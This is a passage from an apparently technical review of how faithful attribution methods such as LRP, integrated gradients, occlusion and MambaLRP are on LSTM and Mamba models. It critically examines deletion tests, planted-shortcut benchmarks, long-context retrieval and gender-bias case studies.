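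Arras and colleagues also measured the squared gap between the network's output and the total relevance of the two numbers. A method that always assigned both numbers zero relevance would score about 0.042 on subtraction. The five failing methods scored 0.04 to 0.05.

The two tasks differ in whether order matters. A network can add by summing the first slot of every step, but to subtract, it has to use its gates to keep track of which number came first. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition fails because the gates are saturated, which makes its way of splitting a sigmoid among several terms inaccurate. The method's results also varied a lot between networks, with a standard deviation of 39 points on the first number. Gradient × Input probably passes because it behaves almost like signal-take-all when the gates are saturated.

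Arras and colleagues attribute occlusion's failure to the unfamiliar inputs it creates by removing one of the two relevant numbers. This can't fully explain the failure, because three quarters of occlusion's total score fell on steps that could be removed without losing a relevant number. The range of the numbers suggests another cause. In the subtraction task, they all lie between 0.5 and 1, so a network could learn to rely on the irrelevant ones to keep its gates at the right values, and a step of all zeros would then disturb it. In the addition task, the numbers can be positive or negative, and a network that has learned to ignore irrelevant numbers of both signs should also ignore a zero, which lies between them.

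Arras and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. The test also favors signal-take-all, whose scores got worse when the networks had more memory cells and could store numbers in their gates.

### Removing words from film reviews

Arras and colleagues ran the first test on real text in 2017, when they introduced the signal-take-all rule. They used a bidirectional LSTM that sorts film review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Its accuracy was 46.3%, or 82.9% when it only had to tell positive from negative. They computed each word's score for the true class in the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words, then removed up to five words per sentence. In correctly classified sentences they started with the highest-scoring word, which should lower accuracy. In misclassified sentences they started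 with the lowest-scoring word, which should raise it.

In both cases, removing words by their LRP scores with signal-take-all changed accuracy more than removing them by their squared-gradient scores. On misclassified sentences, using the squared gradient was worse than removing words at random. It gave its lowest scores to words such as "of" and "into", which hardly affect the prediction, instead of to words that are evidence against the true class.

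The variant of LRP that returns absorbed relevance to the inputs did slightly worse than the ordinary version, even though it fully conserves total relevance.

In 2019, Arras and colleagues compared more methods on the same network and sentences, removing up to three words. They rescaled the change in accuracy so that random removal scores 0 and occlusion based on class probabilities scores 100.

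| Method | Correct sentences, highest score first | Misclassified sentences, lowest score first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |
| Signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, class score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × Input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Proportional rule | 15 | 11 |
| Absolute-value proportional | −1 | −1 |
| Half rule | −3 | 3 |

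The standard deviations reach 16 points in the first column and 5 in the second, so the first column doesn't separate signal-take-all from contextual decomposition or occlusion. The gap between these three methods and Gradient × Input is about twice the larger standard deviation. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reports the same grouping when up to five words are removed.

In the second column, signal-take-all and occlusion on the class score reach nearly the same value, about half the maximum of 100. Both explain only one class score, but the probability also depends on the scores of the other four classes. Much of the shortfall may therefore come from the choice of output rather than from how the methods distribute relevance. Starting LRP from the difference between two class scores might reduce it, but the paper doesn't test this.

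Occlusion is an awkward choice for the top of the scale because it performs almost the same operation as the test. If the LSTM reacts erratically to a missing word, occlusion gives that word a high score, which improves occlusion's test result. The subtraction task shows that this kind of error can be large. The score of 97 is best read as showing that signal-take-all, using a single backward pass, finds the words whose removal hurts performance about as well as removing each word in turn does.

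#### Why a conserving rule can rank words at random

The rules at the bottom of the table also conserve relevance, but conservation guarantees little, as a small example shows. Suppose one decisive word writes 1 into a memory cell, and three filler words follow. The filler words write nothing, but each one holds the forget gate fully open at its own step. The example ignores the output gate and gives the final memory a relevance of 1.

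| Word | Signal-take-all | Half rule | Fall in the memory if we delete the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive word | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| First filler | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Second filler | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Third filler | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both columns of scores sum to 1, but the half rule ranks words by how close they are to the end of the text, and the decisive word ties for the lowest score. In a bidirectional network, the second LSTM reads the text backwards, so there the rule favors words near the start. The resulting order has little to do with sentiment, so removing words in that order should do about as well as removing them at random.

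#### What signal-take-all shows about negation

Signal-take-all would give no relevance to a negation that acted only through the gates. Arras and colleagues averaged the rule's scores over short phrases. In 213 phrases like "not good" that the network classified as negative, the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 for that class and the positive word −1.4. In 347 phrases like "very good", the intensifier averaged 1.1 and the sentiment word 4.5. Since "not" gets a large score, this LSTM evidently handles negation at least partly by writing to its memory.

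In the 2017 paper, Arras and colleagues also found that in 1,104 sentences of at least 19 words, most of the relevance fell in the second half. They attribute this to reviewers putting their verdict at the end. Forgetting alone would make a bidirectional network favor both ends of the sentence about equally. The scores did show that nearly symmetric pattern for the neutral class, where there is no strong verdict.

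### Hybrid documents and verb agreement

Deleting words leaves broken sentences, which Poerner and colleagues consider a weakness of the test. *F-Fidelity* (2024) suggests that the problem is minor for short reviews. With an LSTM, plain removal gave almost the same results as two measures designed to avoid unfamiliar inputs, on the two-class SST-2 reviews and also on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

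Poerner and colleagues tested attribution without removing words. In their first test, they shuffled the sentences of a test set, joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents, and had a network classify each hybrid. If the network predicted "electronics", the word with the highest score for that class should come from a post about electronics. They used two-class Yelp reviews and posts from 20 newsgroups, and discarded hybrids whose predicted class matched none of the ten sentences' classes.

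Their second test uses unmodified Wikipedia sentences cut off before the verb. The network predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. When the prediction is right, the attribution method should give its highest score to the subject, which can be far from the verb.

The recurrent networks were an LSTM, a GRU and quasi-recurrent versions of both. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the top-scoring word was in the right place, with the LSTM first and the GRU second.

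| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 91 / 92 | 79 / 82 | 86 / 90 |
| DeepLIFT, gates as weights | 94 / 91 | 78 / 82 | 85 / 91 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 85 / 84 | 60 / 81 | 78 / 90 |
| Gradient × Input | 81 / 88 | 59 / 79 | 73 / 81 |
| Occlusion | 74 / 80 | 60 / 78 | 86 / 91 |
| LIMSSE | 93 / 94 | 83 / 85 | 67 / 62 |
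| Random word | 70 / 69 | 22 / 20 | 27 / 27 |
| Word before the verb | – | – | 66 / 66 |

LRP and DeepLIFT are the only methods that do well in every column. The Yelp hybrids are a weak test because a randomly chosen word is right 70% of the time. The newsgroup hybrids separate the methods better. For the LSTM, integrated gradients trail LRP by 19 points on these hybrids and barely improve on Gradient × Input. Poerner and colleagues had expected integration to overcome the saturation of the tanh, and they suspect that 50 steps were too few.

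LIMSSE, which the same paper introduces, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on 3,000 random snippets of up to six words. It performs best on newsgroup posts, where a few words are enough, and fails on verb agreement, where the subject may be too far from the other clues to fit in the same snippet.

Always choosing the word before the verb finds the subject 66% of the time. Gradient × Input is only 7 points better on the LSTM, and it is worse on the two quasi-recurrent networks, at 62% and 56%, while LRP reaches 90% and 91% on them. A method that favors recent words can therefore score fairly well on this test without tracking any long-range dependency.

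Both tests rest on a guess about what the network uses. A positive review can contain negative sentences. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" is good evidence for a plural verb, although the test counts only the noun as correct. Jumelet and colleagues later found an LSTM language model that chose singular verbs by default, and a singular subject may matter little in such a model. Poerner and colleagues accept that the absolute figures are unreliable but defend the comparison between methods, which is reasonable if the wrong guesses affect all methods equally.

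They were also skeptical of using human judgments as a standard. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A network may well treat it as evidence for that topic, but a human annotator did not mark it as relevant.

When the network predicted the wrong grammatical number, the top-scoring word should be a noun with the predicted number. LRP met this condition in 52% to 63% of cases, against 12% or 13% for a random word. LRP is therefore useful for finding the words that led to an error, though it fails in over a third of cases.

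### Networks built by hand

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of LSTMs by hand, so that how they compute their outputs was known. One task was to decide whether a string of the letters a to d contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", possibly with other letters in between. Hao built two networks that solve it perfectly. The first keeps counts in its memory cells. The second simulates a finite-state automaton, overwriting its memory at every step with a code for the current state.

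For the string "acb", both "a" and "b" should get relevance. On the counting network, LRP with signal-take-all gave relevance only to "b". The "a" doesn't raise the counter that determines the output, but it makes the "b" count, much as the moneybag makes the coins count.

Hao then repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter, recomputing the scores each time, until none of the four patterns was left. In this version of the deletion test, removing a letter always leaves a valid string. The table gives the average percentage of the string removed, where lower is better.

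| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

LRP does no better than chance on the automaton network because it gives all the relevance to the last letter. The network probably combines its previous state with the new letter at a gate, where signal-take-all drops the state's contribution. The two networks give the same answers, so a user could not tell from their predictions that LRP works much better on one of them.

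LRP did better on a third network, which reads nested brackets and predicts the next closing one. The network's tanh units are so saturated that every gradient method returned zeros. LRP still highlighted the matching bracket, which is consistent with its ability to pass relevance through a latched value.

A network that counts a's and subtracts b's has a memory of zero after equal numbers of each. Hao found that LRP then gave all the letters up to that point a score of zero. This happened in 0.2% of test strings with gates of 0.982 and in 99.8% with nearly saturated gates. The cause is the stabilizer of 0.001, which absorbs nearly all the relevance when the memory is much smaller than 0.001. The implementation that detaches the gates needs no stabilizer, so it would give the a's and b's opposite scores that cancel in the sum.

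### Shortcuts planted in real text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, object that Hao's test uses hand-built networks, which may behave differently from trained ones. They make a similar objection to the arithmetic task. Instead, they planted a shortcut in ordinary training data by adding examples containing special tokens that determine the label. They trained a bidirectional LSTM on the mixture and checked that it used the shortcut. On test sets where only the shortcut predicts the label, it scored at least 99.8%, while a network trained on the original data scored 50%.

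One test uses three kinds of planted shortcut. In the simplest, one token indicates the label. In the second, that token indicates the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens indicates the label. Precision is the share of the shortcut's tokens that a method ranks at the very top. SST-2 sentences average 20 tokens, and IMDB reviews are about ten times as long.

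| Method | SST-2: one token | SST-2: in context | SST-2: order | IMDB: one token | IMDB: in context | IMDB: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

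LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on copies of the text with random words masked. When a single token is decisive, all four methods find it almost every time, so a test with only such cases would have rated them nearly equal. They do worse when one token determines whether another counts, which is close to what a gate does. Gradient × Input drops to 0.35 on long reviews. Running integrated gradients with ten times as many steps changed its results by less than 3%, which suggests that the 50 steps Poerner and colleagues used were not the only reason for its weak result on newsgroups.

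Bastings and colleagues did not include LRP, which would have been useful because signal-take-all might miss a token in cases like the second shortcut. Their results also come from one training run per network, and the rankings changed with the architecture. On BERT, a Transformer, the length of the gradient was by far the best method and Gradient × Input performed poorly.

### Time series and clinical records

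On time series, attribution scores for LSTMs tend to concentrate on the last time steps. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) compares the scores that inputs get in different time windows. For the LSTM, the windows agreed almost perfectly because the methods gave high importance only to the last time steps. The paper's explanation is that the LSTM learned mainly from those steps, but the vanishing saliency that Ismail and colleagues found in 2019 could also be the cause. Masking the early steps and measuring accuracy would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, agreement between windows is poor evidence of faithfulness, since a method that always pointed to the last step would also produce perfect agreement.

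Removal-based tests are also less dependable here than on text. With an LSTM on the boiler data, *F-Fidelity* found that neither plain removal nor ROAR, which retrains the model after removing inputs, could distinguish between explanations.

With synthetic series, researchers can check attribution scores against the features they planted, as Ismail and colleagues did in 2020. They weighted precision by score, so a large score on noise lowers it more than a small one. Patient data have no planted features to check against. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) uses known importance where it is available, but for MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, it measures how the prediction changes when inputs are replaced. The result depends on the replacement value. A blood pressure of zero is impossible in a living patient, and an average value makes a sick patient look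 more typical, so the two choices can favor different attribution methods.

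## Tests of attribution on Mamba

The most extensive test of attribution on Mamba is in the 2024 paper that introduced MambaLRP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared their method with six others on text and images, then used its scores to make claims about how Mamba models reach their predictions.

### The 2024 benchmark

The text tests used Mamba models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on four classification datasets: SST-2 film reviews, short biographies labelled with one of five medical occupations, tweets labelled with one of six emotions, and SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Validation accuracy was between 89% and 94%. The image tests used Vim-S, a small Vision Mamba trained on ImageNet.

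Two of the competing methods, attention rollout and MambaAttr, treat the scan as an implicit attention matrix, and MambaAttr also uses gradients. "Plain LRP" applies the normalization rule but no rule for the scan, the gate or SiLU. The table gives $\Delta A^F$ for the largest language model and for Vim-S. Higher values are better and are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Film reviews | Biographies | SNLI | Tweets | ImageNet (Vim-S) |
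|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.007 | −0.037 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.043 | −1.434 | 0.083 | −1.533 | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.675 | −1.908 | −0.747 | −4.228 | 0.209 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 0.331 | 4.314 | 1.217 |
| Attention rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 0.292 | 0.530 | 2.427 |
| MambaAttr | 0.341 | 5.326 | 0.343 | 3.849 | 2.676 |
| Plain LRP | 0.820 | 5.305 | 0.731 | 5.094 | 2.548 |
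| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 0.899 | 5.637 | 4.715 |

MambaLRP had the highest score on every model and dataset. It beat the next-best method by 76% on Vim-S but by only 4% with the 1.4-billion-parameter model on the tweets. The paper gives no error bars, so the smaller leads may not be reliable.

Much of the improvement over Gradient × Input comes from the normalization rule, which Ali and colleagues had already published for Transformers. Plain LRP achieves 72% to 92% of MambaLRP's gain over Gradient × Input on the largest language model, depending on the dataset, and 54% on Vim-S. The rule's large effect makes sense because without it, the relevance passed back through each normalization layer sums to almost zero.

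The gradient methods got worse on larger models. SmoothGrad did fairly well on the smallest model, and on film reviews it outscored MambaAttr, 1.377 to 1.190. On the two larger models it scored below random on all four datasets. Gradient × Input scored below random in six of those eight cases. Integrated gradients stayed positive throughout, but on the largest model they reached only 27% to 77% of MambaLRP's score.

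Unlike a score near zero, SmoothGrad's $\Delta A^F$ of −4.228 on the tweets means that it found the words that mattered but ranked them in the wrong direction. Reversing a ranking swaps the two deletion orders and flips the sign of $\Delta A^F$, so SmoothGrad's reversed ranking would score 4.228, better than MambaAttr and close to integrated gradients. The paper doesn't explain the negative score. Noise alone is an unlikely cause, because it should push scores toward zero. A systematic sign error could be the cause, such as the one that gradients introduce at SiLU for inputs below about −1.28, but nobody has shown this.

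The competing methods may not have performed as well as they could. Integrated gradients used 30 steps, while work on other language models has used 500 or more. SmoothGrad used the noise level suggested in its original paper, 0.15, for every model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote their own language-model versions of the two attention-based methods because the available code covered only images. By contrast, they tuned their own gamma rule for Vim-S on the same measure used to compare the methods, though the gain was tiny.

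The benchmark is also narrow, because every text task is classification by a fine-tuned model. The deletions also produce inputs unlike any the model was trained on.

### The conservation check

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also plotted the sum of the relevance scores against the model's output, with one point per example, for the smallest language model on film reviews and for Vim-S on ImageNet. Perfect conservation would put every point on the diagonal. The points for Gradient × Input were far from it. Those for MambaLRP were much closer, and the researchers attribute the remaining gap to bias terms in the linear and convolution layers.

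One can test that explanation directly. In the language-model version of MambaLRP, a bias $b$ absorbs relevance equal to its value times its gradient in the detached model. So the output should split exactly into

$$f_c = \sum_t R_t + \sum_b b\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial b}$$

where the second sum runs over every bias entry. The same backward pass provides both sets of gradients. If the two sums don't add up to the output, something other than biases is absorbing relevance, and the likeliest cause is a programming error.

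The relevance that biases absorb varies with the text, even though the biases themselves are fixed. If the convolution's bias adds a constant to the scan's input at every position, the selection parameters, which depend on the tokens, determine how much of that constant enters the state and how long it stays there. An LSTM can store a number entirely in its gates while the candidates stay constant, and a Mamba model could do something similar. The relevance absorbed by biases may therefore contain information about the text that is not attributed to any token.

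Kakati and Puhan found sizeable gaps for MambaLRP on VMamba. Their own method avoids these gaps by explaining the difference in output between the input image and a reference image, which cancels constant terms. Its scores match that difference to floating-point precision.

### Relevant tokens in long contexts

To test how far back in a text Mamba uses information, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues gave the pretrained 130-million-parameter model 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens and had it generate ten tokens of a summary for each. For each generated token, they recorded how far back the ten most relevant tokens were. Most were among the last few tokens of the context, but some were spread throughout it. In one example, the model gave 1972 as an album's release year, and the relevance scores highlighted dates earlier in the text. They conclude that Mamba can retrieve information over long distances.

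The example is reasonable evidence, but the distribution of distances is weak evidence because it includes the ten most relevant tokens for every prediction, even if the prediction depends on fewer. If eight recent tokens determined each prediction, the other two places would go to whichever remaining tokens had the highest scores, even if those scores were near zero. Over 127 texts with ten generated tokens each, that would add 2,540 entries scattered across the context, just as random scores would.

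Relevance on distant tokens doesn't show that a model is making good use of distant information. In the paper's comparison with Transformers, relevance spread most evenly over the context in Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, which also had more distant relevant tokens than Mamba or Llama-3. But Llama-2 was trained with a context length of 4,096 tokens, and beyond that length its output turned into repeated nonsense. Many of its relevant tokens were line breaks or the marker that opens a text.

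The tokens scored as relevant for Mamba were more meaningful, but its summaries could have been written with little information from the text. For an 8,000-token document about a shopping mall, Mamba wrote that the mall is "located in the heart of the city", while Llama-3 named two of the stores. A direct test would be to remove the distant tokens that the scores highlight and check whether the prediction changes.

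Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, give another reason for caution. They prove, for a simplified continuous-time Mamba, that later tokens' vectors tend to align with the first token's vector as depth grows. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, they observed that implicit attention concentrates on the first token, more strongly in later layers. The same effect might appear in LRP scores, though they did not measure those. Because the first token is the most distant one, its relevance would then look like a long-range dependency even if the token carried no particular information.

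Mamba's long-range abilities look weaker in retrieval tests. In the flag experiment from *Beyond State Capacity*, two Mamba-2 models had to find a phone number in a phone book. The prompt named the person before the phone book began, so the models only had to remember one number. Accuracy still fell steadily as the phone book got longer. Adding the flag, the word "target" in front of the right entry, more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phone books.

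The researchers traced the failure to the model identifying the right entry too late. They trained linear classifiers to tell, from each layer's token vectors, whether a token belonged to that entry. With the flag, the classifiers could do this after one or two layers. Without it, they reached full accuracy only after almost ten layers, and the selection gates reflected the information several layers after that. By then, some of the layers that should have stored the number had already processed it with badly set gates.

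Pitorro and Treviso suggest a related explanation for the retrieval failures they found, that Mamba's focus on relevant tokens is sparse and decays with distance. The two findings show that a Mamba model can't be relied on to use a token from thousands of positions back, though it may sometimes do so. Since MambaLRP treats the gates as constants, it could show that the right phone number contributed little to the answer, but not that a gate had failed to store it.

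### Passkeys and gendered words

The passkey test is better evidence because the researchers know where the answer is. They hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences, at eleven depths in contexts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and asked a 2.8-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Mamba model to complete "The passkey is". They checked whether the two most relevant tokens included the passkey. They used two because the most relevant token in most examples was the one just before the answer. They call this measure explanation-based retrieval accuracy and report that MambaLRP accurately located the information the model used.

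This check is useful because random scores would rarely pick the passkey out of 2,000 tokens. It is less useful for judging the model, since the metric assumes that the attribution scores are right. When the scores pointed to room 6300 instead of the passkey sentence, the researchers concluded that the model had answered correctly for the wrong reason. But the model may have used the right sentence, and the scores may have been wrong. Changing the room number to 6400 would help distinguish these explanations. If the model still answered 6300, it must have been able to use the passkey sentence. The paper reports no such test.

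The third case study concerns gender bias in the occupation classifiers. The researchers counted how often gendered words appeared among the five most relevant tokens of a biography. The table's figures for the three Transformers come from an earlier study.

| Occupation | GPT-2 base | T5 base | RoBERTa base | Mamba-130M | Mamba-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
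| Nurse | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.058 | 0.042 |

In Mamba-130M, all the gendered words for nurses were female. The paper concludes that Mamba depends less on gendered words than the Transformers do, and that larger Mamba models depend on them less than smaller ones. The comparison with Transformers is doubtful for RoBERTa, whose figures are almost the same as Mamba-130M's, and the conclusion about size is based on two models.

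Tokenization could also explain part of the difference. In one of the paper's examples, the Mamba tokenizer splits "NURSE PRACTITIONER" into seven pieces. If the model relies on that phrase, its pieces can fill all five places and exclude "she", even if "she" also influences the prediction. Replacing "she" with "he" throughout the biographies and measuring the change in the nurse logit would show how much the prediction depends on the pronoun without this problem.

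### Tests by other researchers

Researchers with competing methods have also tested MambaLRP, and their favorable results deserve more weight because they have no stake in its success. On VMamba, Kakati and Puhan's method beat MambaLRP only narrowly, and the lead depended on how they replaced the pixels. They chose the settings on one set of images and tested on another, which the 2024 benchmark doesn't report doing.

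Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, compared their own attribution method with MambaLRP, integrated gradients and Layer-CAM on video classifiers, using three sizes of VideoMamba and three datasets. MambaLRP had the highest joint faithfulness over space and time for every combination of model size and dataset. Their own method needs only a forward pass, and they describe its faithfulness as competitive with that of methods that need more computation.

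Trędowicz and colleagues also raise an objection that applies to LRP. VideoMamba's classifier takes a normalized vector, so the logit depends on the vector's direction but not its length. Suppose one token contributes $(3, 4)$ to that vector and another contributes $(1.5, 2)$. Removing the second token doesn't change the direction or the logit, but LRP with a detached denominator still gives that token a third of the logit. That share isn't absurd, since removing only the first token wouldn't change the logit either, but the scores can't predict the effect of removing a single token. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore score each contribution by the direction in which the logit changes.

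They also point out that VideoMamba's backward scan ends with the first frame, just before the position the classifier reads. An attribution method may therefore favor the first frame because of the scan order rather than the frame's content. The same concern applies to any text model that reads its prediction from the last token.

The only independent comparison on language here is by Pitorro and Treviso, who found that MambaLRP did badly on copying but well on translation.

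None of these studies tests MambaLRP on Mamba-2 or on a hybrid language model. *Less is More* (2025) tests attribution on a hybrid image model, MambaVision, and on Vision Mamba, using 5,000 correctly classified images for each. It proposes a black-box method that finds small sets of image regions sufficient to explain a prediction. Among the methods it compares, it singles out RISE as a robust baseline. RISE scores regions by randomly masking the image many times. It needs no rules for gates or scans, so its good result doesn't show whether those rules work on hybrids.

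Attribution benchmarks for language models mostly leave out recurrent models. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark covers GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, all Transformers. It tests how well a method ranks internal components, rather than input tokens. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the others' activations with values from a different prompt, and measures how much of the original behavior remains. This is less unnatural than deleting words because the replacement values come from a real prompt. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) added new tasks and finer-grained components to the benchmark, but only for Llama. Its method, which learns the ranking by gradient descent, scored 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method doesn't depend on attention, so in principle one could also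 apply it to Mamba's gates.

*ICE* (2026) tested how the removal method affects results in Transformers, either deleting tokens or replacing them with retrieved text. For Hindi, compared with deletion, replacement raised the faithfulness of GPT-2's gradient scores from 65.4% to 68.8% but lowered that of Llama 3.1's to 35.1%, which the paper classes as "anti-faithful". A method's apparent faithfulness can thus depend on both the model and how tokens are removed. Negative scores like SmoothGrad's on the larger Mamba models might also change if the deleted words were replaced with more natural text.

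Long generations are also hard to attribute because later words depend on earlier ones. Suppose the first generated word depends entirely on prompt word A, and the second depends 90% on the first generated word and 10% on prompt word B. Scoring the second word against the prompt alone gives A no credit. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass the influence back through the generated words, which gives A 90% and B 10%. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3, this method improved faithfulness by up to 40% on average.

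When Mamba wrote ten-token summaries, some of the recent tokens with high scores may have been ones it had just generated, so the same correction could reveal evidence further back. The correction accepts scores from any attribution method, so it would work with MambaLRP, needing one backward pass per generated token. But it sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1, so the results would no longer add up to the logit.
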